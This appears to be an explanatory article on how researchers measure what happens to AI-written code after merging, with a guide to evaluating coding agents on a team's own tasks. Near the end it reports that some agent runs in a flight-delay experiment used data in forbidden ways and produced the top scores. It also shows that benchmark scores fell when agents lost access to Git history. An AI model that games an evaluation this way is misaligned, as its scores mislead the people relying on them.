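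## Following AI-written code after it is merged

The benchmarks for later changes have to simulate a project's future, whereas a real project records it. Its version history contains every change, who submitted it and what later changes did to it, so researchers can follow AI-written code for months in software that people use. These are the usual measures:

| Measure | What researchers count | How it can mislead |
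|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | The share of pull requests that maintainers merge | Some rejections have nothing to do with quality |
| Revert rate | The share of commits that a later commit undoes | People often repair a fault without undoing the commit |
| Survival | How long a line lasts before somebody changes or deletes it | A line can last because nobody uses it |
| Later bug fixes | Fixes to the same code within some period | Nobody may have noticed the bug yet |
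| New warnings | Static-analysis warnings that appear with a change | Some warnings are false alarms |
| Traced vulnerabilities | Published security flaws that a particular commit caused | Most flaws have no public fix to trace |

Comparing these figures with those for human code is hard because nobody assigns AI to projects at random. Teams that adopt AI differ from teams that don't, and people choose which tasks to give it. Reviewers also reject some of the worst code before it is merged, and much AI-written code isn't labeled as such.

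### Projects before and after Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) dealt with the differences between teams. The study found 806 GitHub projects with settings files for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and used the date such a file was first committed as the adoption date. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

Fast-growing projects may be more likely to try a new tool, and they would collect more warnings anyway. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in a similar group over the same months. Here is an example with invented numbers:

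| | Warnings before | Warnings after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopt Cursor | 200 | 300 | 50% |
| Similar projects that don't | 120 | 150 | 25% |

After adoption, the Cursor projects have twice as many warnings as the others, but they also had more before. Their warnings rose by 50%, from 200 to 300, while warnings in the other projects rose by 25%. If we looked only at the Cursor projects, we would attribute the whole 50% increase to Cursor. Difference-in-differences assumes that without Cursor their warnings would also have risen by 25%, to 250. The estimated effect is therefore a 20% increase (300/250).

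The estimate depends on the assumption of parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the tool. If teams adopted Cursor just as they began a large new feature, the estimate would include the feature's growth in Cursor's effect. Nobody can observe what the adopters would have done without Cursor, but researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends in the months before adoption. In this study, they did on all five outcomes. He and colleagues had also matched each adopter with up to three projects that had the same main language and similar recent activity, for a total of 1,380 matched projects.

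| Outcome | Estimated effect of adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |

The gain in speed was brief. Projects added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, and the effect was gone after two months. Warnings and complexity stayed high. (The paper's discussion puts the rise in complexity at 25%, but its results table has 41.6%.)

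Warnings and complexity are counted across the whole project here, so a larger codebase has more of both. In a second model, which accounts for how size, speed and quality affect one another from month to month, adopting Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. Most of the extra warnings therefore seem to come from writing more code, not from worse code per line.

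A settings file shows that somebody tried Cursor, but not how much the team used it. The comparison projects may have used other AI tools, so the study estimates the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, not the effect of using AI compared with using none. The quality effects were larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor settings made at least 80% of the commits, which supports the view that Cursor caused them.

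*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the method to agents that open their own pull requests. In 401 projects with no trace of earlier AI editors, commits rose by 36% and lines added by 77%. In 117 projects that had used an AI editor before, neither rose significantly. Complexity rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second. However, complexity in the second group was already higher than in the comparison projects two months before the first agent pull request. The agents can't have caused that earlier difference, so the 43% is less reliable than the Cursor results.

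### Pull requests by agents

Agarwal and colleagues drew on AIDev, the dataset behind most field studies of agents. *AIDev* (2026) contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Many researchers use a subset of 33,596 pull requests, with reviews and comments, from projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). Codex opened 65% of these and Claude Code only 459, according to figures in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), so an average over the subset mostly reflects Codex.

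Published acceptance rates vary widely. Maintainers merged 61% of the 11,048 closed agent pull requests in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which covers projects with at least 500 stars. They merged about 54% of the bug fixes in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which excludes Codex. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests by Claude Code. These rates aren't directly comparable because the studies cover different agents, projects and kinds of work.

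Acceptance rates depend heavily on the kind of work. Suppose maintainers accept 90% of documentation changes and 50% of bug fixes, whoever wrote them. If documentation makes up 80% of an agent's pull requests and 20% of people's, and the rest are bug fixes, the agent's acceptance rate is 82% and people's is 58%. The mix does differ in AIDev, where new features account for 43.0% of the agents' pull requests and 29.4% of the human ones.

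*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study that compared Claude Code's pull requests with human ones by the same developers in the same projects, and found that maintainers merged Claude Code's less often. This comparison removes the differences between teams, but the developers still chose which tasks to give the agent.

Acceptance is also a noisy sign of quality. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* describes a hand-labelled sample in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, from duplicates, and from failing builds or tests. Acceptance may also involve little human judgement. Of the 11,048 closed pull requests, 1,249 had no comment from a person. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopt these agents.

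### Finding out which code AI wrote

AIDev covers only agents that open pull requests under a recognisable name. For *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for other traces, such as agents' email addresses, signatures in commit messages and settings files. They found 850,157 commits with signs of Claude Code up to late 2025. Many adoption studies look only for an agent's own account, a method that would have found 28,154 of these commits, or 3.3%.

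| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits that Khosravani and Mockus found |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Much of the contrast comes from how people work. Many projects squash a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which can erase the agent's name. Claude Code usually works on a developer's own machine and adds its name to the commits it makes there.

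The mix of work agents do also differs between pull requests and commits. Features make up 45% of Devin's classified pull requests but 21% of its commits, while fixes make up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. Whether a study concludes that Devin mostly adds features or mostly fixes code could therefore depend on which record it uses.

Labels that attribute code to agents can be wrong too. An agent's instruction file shows that a project has adopted the agent, but *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that it doesn't prove the agent wrote any particular line. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes an audit of 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. An agent had made substantive changes in 88.9% of them, and 6.2% were human work.

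Unlabelled AI code causes the opposite problem, because researchers count it as human. If AI wrote 30% of the "human" lines in a study, a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 7. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) work on detecting agents' commits that carry no signature.

### How long the code lasts

One way to test whether AI code is disposable is to check whether people rewrite it sooner than human code. GitClear, which sells code analytics, has reported that developers revise a growing share of code within two weeks and suggested that AI assistance is the reason. Independent studies don't clearly support this.

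Rahman and colleagues followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025. They treated Devin separately from the four agents that developers supervise more closely. Within two weeks, people or agents had changed 9.6% of the human-written lines, 8.3% of the supervised agents' lines and 12.0% of Devin's.

The measure for longer periods is a hazard ratio, which compares how likely two kinds of line are to change at any given moment. The ratio was 0.76 for the supervised agents, so their lines were about a quarter less likely to change at any given moment than human lines in the same project. For Devin it was 0.95, which is not significantly different from 1.

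Other studies have reached different results. Of those that Rahman and colleagues review, one found that human-written lines last longer than those of every agent, and another found no clear difference. To learn how much the methods matter, Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of their own analysis. The results for supervised agents, mostly Copilot, changed in size but almost never in direction, while the results for Devin depended on the method. When the researchers compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 versions showed people changing Devin's lines sooner than human ones. But lines are not independent, because one commit that reformats a file can change thousands of them at once. After the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 versions showed a difference, no more than chance would produce. Comparisons within projects showed no difference.

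The choice of files to include can matter as much. Many projects contain copies of outside packages, and updating one replaces all its lines at once. These copies and other generated files held 34.1% of the human lines but under 4% of the agents'. With them included, 50.3% of human lines changed, compared with 30.1% without them, which would make human code look short-lived.

Survival doesn't show why code changed, because a line stops surviving whether it was extended or repaired. Researchers usually infer the reason from words in the commit message, which can lead to serious errors. In earlier work by Rahman and colleagues, a search for "auth", meant to find security work, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits.

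### Reverts and later fixes

Khosravani and Mockus compared how often later commits undid AI and human commits in the same projects. The revert rate was 1.1% for Claude Code and 1.6% for people. For Aider, another coding tool, it was 0.17%, compared with 0.90% for people. OpenHands commits were reverted more often than human ones, at 1.38% compared with 1.03%.

For each bug that people later fixed, one study checked whether AI had made the previous commit to the same file. If an agent made 30% of a project's commits, one would expect its commits to come before about 30% of the fixes. Claude Code's commits came before only a third as many fixes as its share would predict, and OpenHands and Aider were also below their shares.

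The method counts only fixes by people, so the result may not mean that AI code has fewer bugs. Another study that Rahman and colleagues summarise checked whether a pull request needed a verified fix to the same file within 30 days. The odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for human ones. If 10% of human pull requests needed a fix, about 15% of agents' would. The agent that made the original pull request also made 69.6% of the fixes to agents' code, so a count of human fixes would miss most of the agents' bugs in such projects.

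Both results also cover only merged code, after reviewers have rejected some of the faulty changes. Suppose an agent submits 100 changes, 40 of them faulty, and reviewers catch 30 of the faulty ones. Of the 70 changes they merge, 10 (14%) are faulty. Suppose people also submit 100 changes, 20 of them faulty, and reviewers catch 5. Of the 95 they merge, 15 (16%) are faulty. The agent's merged code looks slightly better, although the agent submitted twice as many faulty changes and made more work for reviewers.

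### Technical debt in AI commits

Technical debt is the extra work that shortcuts in code create later. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, measured it in 6,299 projects, using 302,579 commits with explicit AI signatures. They ran static analysers on the changed files before and after each commit, and counted a problem as new if it appeared on a line that the commit had changed. Then they checked whether each new problem was still in the latest version.

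The study found 484,366 new issues in 9.1% of the commits. Code smells made up 89.3% of these, and the AI commits removed slightly more smells than they added. But they added about 1.5 security issues for each one they removed. By the end of the study, 22.7% of the new issues were still there. The share was about the same for issues less than three months old (21.3%) as for those over nine months old (22.8%), so issues that disappear seem to do so early.

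Some of the issues were bugs. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, Devin added a call that passed a value named `cache` without defining it. As with the misspelled export function, nothing failed until somebody used that feature. The maintainer fixed the bug 42 days later.

The researchers checked 99 of the issues by hand, and about one in seven was a false alarm. A more serious gap is that they didn't measure human commits, because they couldn't be sure which commits were free of AI. The study therefore doesn't show whether 9.1% is high. *VibeGuard* (2026) cites a CodeRabbit comparison that found 1.7 times as many issues in AI-generated code as in human code. But CodeRabbit sells automated code review, so it gains when people worry about AI code.

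Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, propose a clean comparison of human and AI code. Despite its title, the paper has no findings, because it is a registered report, which sets out a study's questions and methods before the researchers collect the data. They plan to have agents resolve issues that people resolved before 2021, when AI had written almost none of the code, from the same starting point. Static analysers would then compare the two versions. This would remove the doubts about authorship and task choice, but the human fixes have been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training.

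### Vulnerabilities traced to AI commits

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, used a security scanner to compare each project before and after a commit. "Vibe-coded" commits, where people left the code to the agent, added 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for commits that people and agents wrote together and 0.12 for human-only commits. People may choose to vibe-code different kinds of software, so the gap can't be attributed to the agent alone. Still, the small difference between joint and human-only commits suggests that human involvement matters more than the use of AI.

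Scanner findings are only possible flaws, while Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* starts from published flaws. It traces each flaw from the commit that fixed it back through the Git history to the commit that introduced the faulty lines, and looks for an AI signature on that earlier commit. A language model then assesses whether the commit really caused the flaw.

By 24 March 2026 the team had linked 78 of 46,831 security notices to AI. This 0.17% does not measure AI's share of vulnerabilities, because only 24% of the notices came with a fix to trace and many AI commits carry no signature. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that the count is a lower bound and that the real number is probably 5 to 10 times higher. He gave the example of OpenClaw, a project that seems to be largely AI-written and has more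 than 300 security notices. The team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of those notices.

The monthly count of vulnerabilities in AI-generated code rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Much of the rise may come from greater use of AI, so it doesn't show that AI code became less secure. Khosravani and Mockus found that AI's share of commits in projects that use it grew from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026.

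The total number of published vulnerabilities is also a poor measure. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that JFrog, which sells software security tools, examined 55 vulnerabilities published from one repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. Invented flaws inflate the total but rarely come with a real fix to trace.

### Field data and benchmarks

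Both kinds of evidence show that code grows more complex as AI adds to it. Structural erosion rose in most SlopCodeBench runs, and complexity rose in the projects that adopted Cursor. Both also show that security needs explicit attention, since agents left most of the flaws in LSCBench open and AI commits added more security warnings than they removed. The sizes of the security problems can't be compared, because the LSCBench cases were chosen to be hard.

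Studies differ on how badly agents' code ages. In SWE-Milestone, agents solved far fewer stages when they built on their own earlier work than when they tackled each stage separately, but merged agent code in real projects lasts about as long as human code. Review probably explains much of this difference, along with repairs people make between agents' changes. Acceptance rates differ too. METR's maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed tests, while real projects merged 61% of pull requests. Agents on real projects can revise their work after comments, and their users choose what to submit.

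Field results also go out of date quickly, because researchers have to wait to see what happens to the code. Rahman and colleagues published in November 2026 but followed code merged by mid-2025. In their data, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.95 overall but 0.61 for pull requests merged from 16 May 2025 onwards, which means that its later code outlasted human code. The lower ratio might be due to a newer version of Devin, easier tasks, or the shorter time in which anyone could have changed the later code.

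The Cursor study covers an even earlier period, and many of its projects adopted the editor before its agent became the default mode in February 2025. He et al. repeated their analysis on projects that adopted Cursor before and after that change, and the main results held. No study has yet followed code from the models of late 2026 long enough to show whether those results still hold.

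## Running an evaluation on your own code

Published results describe other people's projects, and the field studies mostly describe older models. A team can measure the quality of a tool's code in its own project with a few hundred tasks from its own history and about a week of a reviewer's time. The steps below are to set the objective, run the tests, then analyse and report. This is roughly the order in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that NIST, the US standards institute, released in January 2026.

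### Start from a decision

Basedash, a software company, wanted to switch to a model that cost 70% less. *Our AI benchmark couldn't detect a 7-point regression* reports that the current model scored 63.1% on the company's benchmark and the cheaper one scored 55.9%. The benchmark could only detect gaps of about 10 points or more, so it could not detect this difference or most of the changes the company ships, which are worth 1 to 3 points.

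In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends that, before running an evaluation, a team write down the smallest difference that would change its decision and check whether the planned number of tasks can detect it.

The rest of this section uses an invented example. A team wants to decide whether an agent should make the first attempt at its routine bug fixes, which each take an engineer two hours.

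### Sample recent tasks

The team lists all its completed fixes for bugs first reported after the model's training cutoff and picks 200 at random. For each fix, it restores the repository to its state just before the fix and gives the agent the original bug report. It leaves out later comments, which may contain the solution.

Jarmak points out that the relevant date is when the task's material first became public, not when somebody added it to a test. Private code is much less likely to be in training data, but following the same rule takes little effort.

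The agent should also be unable to look up the answer. When Cursor blocked access to the repositories' Git history and restricted internet access on SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. In a company's repository, the fix is often a few commits after the version the agent receives, so the team should delete the later history from the agent's copy.

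Past bug fixes are a selective sample. If the team only uses fixes that came with tests, it will test the tool mostly on the best-tested parts of the project. Abandoned work leaves no merged fix, so it is missing from the sample. The team should record how many tasks it left out and why.

Tasks from real work can be much harder than public ones. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* tested agents on 43 tasks from companies' mature repositories, using the kind of requirements document a product team would write. The best of 11 combinations of model and harness delivered everything requested on 14.0% of the tasks.

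### Fix the set-up

Jarmak lists what has to stay the same throughout a test: the model version, its settings, the exact prompts, the repository commit, the tools and permissions, and the versions of the harness and the grader. If the provider doesn't offer a fixed model version, the team should record the dates of the runs. The number of attempts and the limits on time, tokens and memory also need to stay the same.

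Memory and processor limits can change an agent's score by several points. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones, partly because fewer runs crashed. Generous limits also let the agent install large packages and run tests that need a lot of memory. Anthropic advises scepticism about any score gap under 3 points unless the set-ups match.

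When a test machine fails, the team should rerun the task without counting the failure against the tool, and report how often this happened. Before the real runs, the team should do control runs on the unchanged code and the human fix. Jarmak also tried an "agent" that only repeated its instructions, and some of her graders gave it credit.

### Grade from cheap to expensive

The agent's 200 changes go through five checks, and each check covers only the changes that passed the previous one. The strengthened tests are extra tests that the team wrote for this evaluation and checked with mutation testing. The blinded reviewer is an engineer who doesn't know which changes came from the agent.

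| Check | Changes that pass | Headline it would support |
|---|---|---|
| The project builds | 198 | 99% of its changes build |
| The project's own tests | 160 | 80% pass our tests |
| Strengthened tests | 140 | 70% also pass tests for likely mistakes |
| Security tests | 120 | 60% also resist the attacks we tried |
| A blinded reviewer | 80 | A reviewer would merge 40% as submitted |

All five headlines are true of the same 200 changes. Running the quickest checks first reduces the number of changes the reviewer has to read from 200 to 120. But one unfair test can remove a good change before the reviewer sees it, so the team should mix a few randomly chosen failures into the review to see whether the reviewer accepts any.

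The reviewer also gets 60 past bug fixes by the team's own engineers, stripped of names and mixed in with the agent's. The reviewer shouldn't have written or approved any of the engineers' fixes. If the reviewer accepts 42 of the 60, or 70%, the agent's adjusted score is 40/70, or 57%.

The reviewer accepted 80 of the 120 agent changes that reached review, or 67%, almost the same rate as for human changes. After the adjustment, review lowers the agent's score only from 60% to 57%. Most of the agent's real failures are in the tests, so the team should look there first. Without the human changes for comparison, the team would have mistaken code quality for the agent's main weakness, because review rejected 40 changes, more than any other check.

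The human changes should go through the same tests. If some of them fail the security tests, people also pass all five checks less than 70% of the time, and the 57% figure understates how well the agent compares with them.

### How uncertain the 40% is

A different random draw of 200 tasks would have given a somewhat different result. The usual 95% confidence interval for a share p of n tasks is

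p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.40 and n = 200, the 95% interval is 40% ± 6.8 points, or about 33% to 47%. If the team repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the agent's true rate on bug fixes of this kind. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for unfair tests or an unusually strict reviewer.

For the 99% that build, the same formula gives a range of 97.6% to 100.4%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that methods based on the central limit theorem, like this one, usually make results look far too certain when there are fewer than a few hundred tasks. The Wilson interval, which standard statistics software includes, gives 96.4% to 99.7%. For the 14.0% result on companies' repositories (6 of 43 tasks), it gives about 7% to 27%.

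The adjusted score is less certain than the 40%, because the human baseline is also an estimate. Dividing both ends of the interval by 0.70 gives 47% to 67%. Including the uncertainty in the baseline, which comes from only 60 changes, widens the interval to about 45% to 72%.

Any error bars need a label stating what they show, because a bar of one standard error is about half as wide as a 95% interval and contains the true value only about two thirds of the time. Stats for Evals' *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* notes that many published bars have no label, and that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran a statistical test.

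### Comparing two tools

Suppose the team is choosing between two tools, A and B, and tests each on its own set of 200 tasks. If both have a true rate of about 40%, chance alone will often produce a gap of several points. The gap must exceed 1.96 × √(0.24/200 + 0.24/200), or about 10 points, to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Even if the true gap is 10 points, the measured gap will fall below that threshold about half the time.

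Giving both tools the same tasks narrows this at no extra cost. Suppose that the reviewer accepts 80 of tool A's changes and 96 of tool B's, as follows:

| | B accepted | B not accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepted | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| A not accepted | 28 | 92 | 120 |
| Total | 96 | 104 | 200 |

B leads by 8 points. If the two sets of tasks had been different, the 95% interval for that lead would run from −2 to 18 points, so the team couldn't tell the tools apart. But an easy task tends to be easy for both tools, and a paired comparison removes that shared difficulty. The variance of the difference (the square of its standard error) is

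(variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B) / n

The covariance measures how much the two tools tend to succeed on the same tasks. Here the numerator falls from 0.490 to 0.194, and the interval shrinks to about 2 to 14 points. If one tool's success on a task were unrelated to the other's, the covariance would be zero and pairing would not narrow the interval.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired pass/fail results, uses only the 40 tasks on which the tools disagree. If the tools were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would happen about 1.7% of the time.

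The team can use the same reasoning to decide how many tasks to collect. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap, it needs about 380 tasks per tool if each tool gets different tasks. If both tools get the same tasks and their results differ on a fifth of them, it needs about 160.

Both tools must start from exactly the same task. Jarmak had to abandon the pairing in one of her designs because one system received a transformed copy of the repository. The reviewer should see the two solutions at different times, or the first will influence their judgement of the second.

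Five tools make ten pairs to compare. If the tools were all equally good and the comparisons were independent, the usual 5% threshold would give a 40% chance of wrongly finding at least one tool better than another. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, adjusts the results for every pair to correct for this.

### Repeated runs

The same agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents based on three open-weight models ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. For each set-up, the best and worst runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Scores still varied when the temperature (the randomness of the model's choice of words) was set to zero.

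In one example, two runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent on the whole benchmark, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Newer models' scores may vary less between runs, but the amount differs by model. Across three runs of *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of changing web applications, Claude Opus 4.8's score varied about six times as much as Claude Fable 5's.

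Repeating a single task is a poor way to rank tools. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had three agents on two models improve the same program for predicting flight delays, with 52 runs per combination of agent and model. When they compared two combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

Runs of the same task aren't independent, because they share its difficulty. Suppose the team runs its agent five times on each of the 200 tasks and treats the results as 1,000 separate tasks. The interval would be 40% ± 3.0 points, which is too narrow. The variance of the average is really

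(B + W/k) / n

Here B measures how much the success rate differs between tasks, W measures how much results differ between runs of the same task, k is the number of runs per task and n is the number of tasks. For a 40% success rate, B and W add up to 0.24. If B is 0.14 and W is 0.10, five runs give an interval of ± 5.5 points, compared with ± 6.8 for one run. Even unlimited runs would only reduce the interval to ± 5.2, while 1,000 different tasks run once each would give ± 3.0. So if the team can find more tasks, adding them is a better use of the budget than adding runs.

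This mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. In the team's example, the incorrect interval is about 45% too narrow. Averaging each task's runs first and calculating the interval from the 200 averages corrects the mistake.

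NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. People often confuse the two. More runs can make the estimate of the first as precise as needed, but the precision of the second estimate also depends on how many questions the benchmark has. A team that wants to know how a tool will do on next year's bugs needs to estimate its accuracy on the wider set.

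Jarmak suggests at least three runs per set-up. The team can run the automated checks on every run and send the reviewer one run per task, chosen at random beforehand. If the tool will make several attempts in practice and keep the best, the team should test it that way, but choose between attempts using only the checks that will be available then. The team should also reject attempts that break the rules before picking the best one. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of the 312 runs used data in forbidden ways, and those 10 included the seven highest-scoring runs.

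### Cost, reviewer time and revision

If each attempt costs $1.50 in model use, the 200 attempts cost $300, or $3.75 for each of the 80 accepted changes, including the cost of failed attempts. If the reviewer spends 12 minutes on each of the 120 changes, the review takes 24 hours, or 18 minutes per accepted change. At $100 an hour, the review costs $2,400, eight times the cost of model use.

The cost of using a model can differ widely between tools. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 a run through the agent pi and $1.86 through Claude Code, mostly because the provider reused more of pi's earlier input from cache. Since prices change, a report should give token counts and the date of the prices used.

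Reviewer time is easy to record if you plan for it. The maintainers in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) noted how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves.

The 80 accepted fixes would have taken the invented team's engineers 160 hours, and the reviewer spent 24, so the agent saved 136 hours. At the bottom of the confidence interval, 33%, there would be about 66 accepted fixes, and the saving after review would still be about 109 hours. The agent is therefore worth using for first attempts, and a more precise score wouldn't change that, although a choice between two tools might well need one. The calculation leaves out any time lost later to faults that the reviewer missed, which the team can only learn by following the merged changes.

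Real contributors can also revise their changes in response to comments. Suppose the agent receives the reviewer's comments on the 40 rejected changes and the reviewer accepts 22 of the revised versions. The acceptance rate is then 40% as submitted and 51% after one round of comments, and the team should report both. If the second review takes 6 minutes per change, the reviewer spends 28 hours in total, or about 16 minutes per accepted change. The 51% can't be divided by 70%, since the human changes weren't revised after this review. The agent should also receive only the kind of feedback it will get in practice, so it shouldn't see the results of hidden tests.

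### Rewriting common claims

| Claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "99% of its code is valid" | 99% of its changes parsed or built. That is normal for current tools on many tasks, and is no evidence that the code does what was asked. |
| "It scores 80% on a benchmark" | This model, in this harness, passed the tests on 80% of that benchmark's tasks. Some of those changes may be wrong, and a maintainer would probably accept fewer. |
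| "Half of AI code is insecure" | On short exercises about four weaknesses, with no mention of security, models wrote the insecure version 44% of the time. The rate for ordinary code is unknown. |
| "Tool B beats tool A by 2 points" | The tools are too close to rank, unless both did the same tasks many times in matching set-ups. |
| "The code is formally verified" | A verifier proved that the code meets its written postconditions, which may not describe what was asked. |
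| "It is 57% as good as our engineers" | A reviewer accepted its first attempts 57% as often as past human changes, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 72%. |
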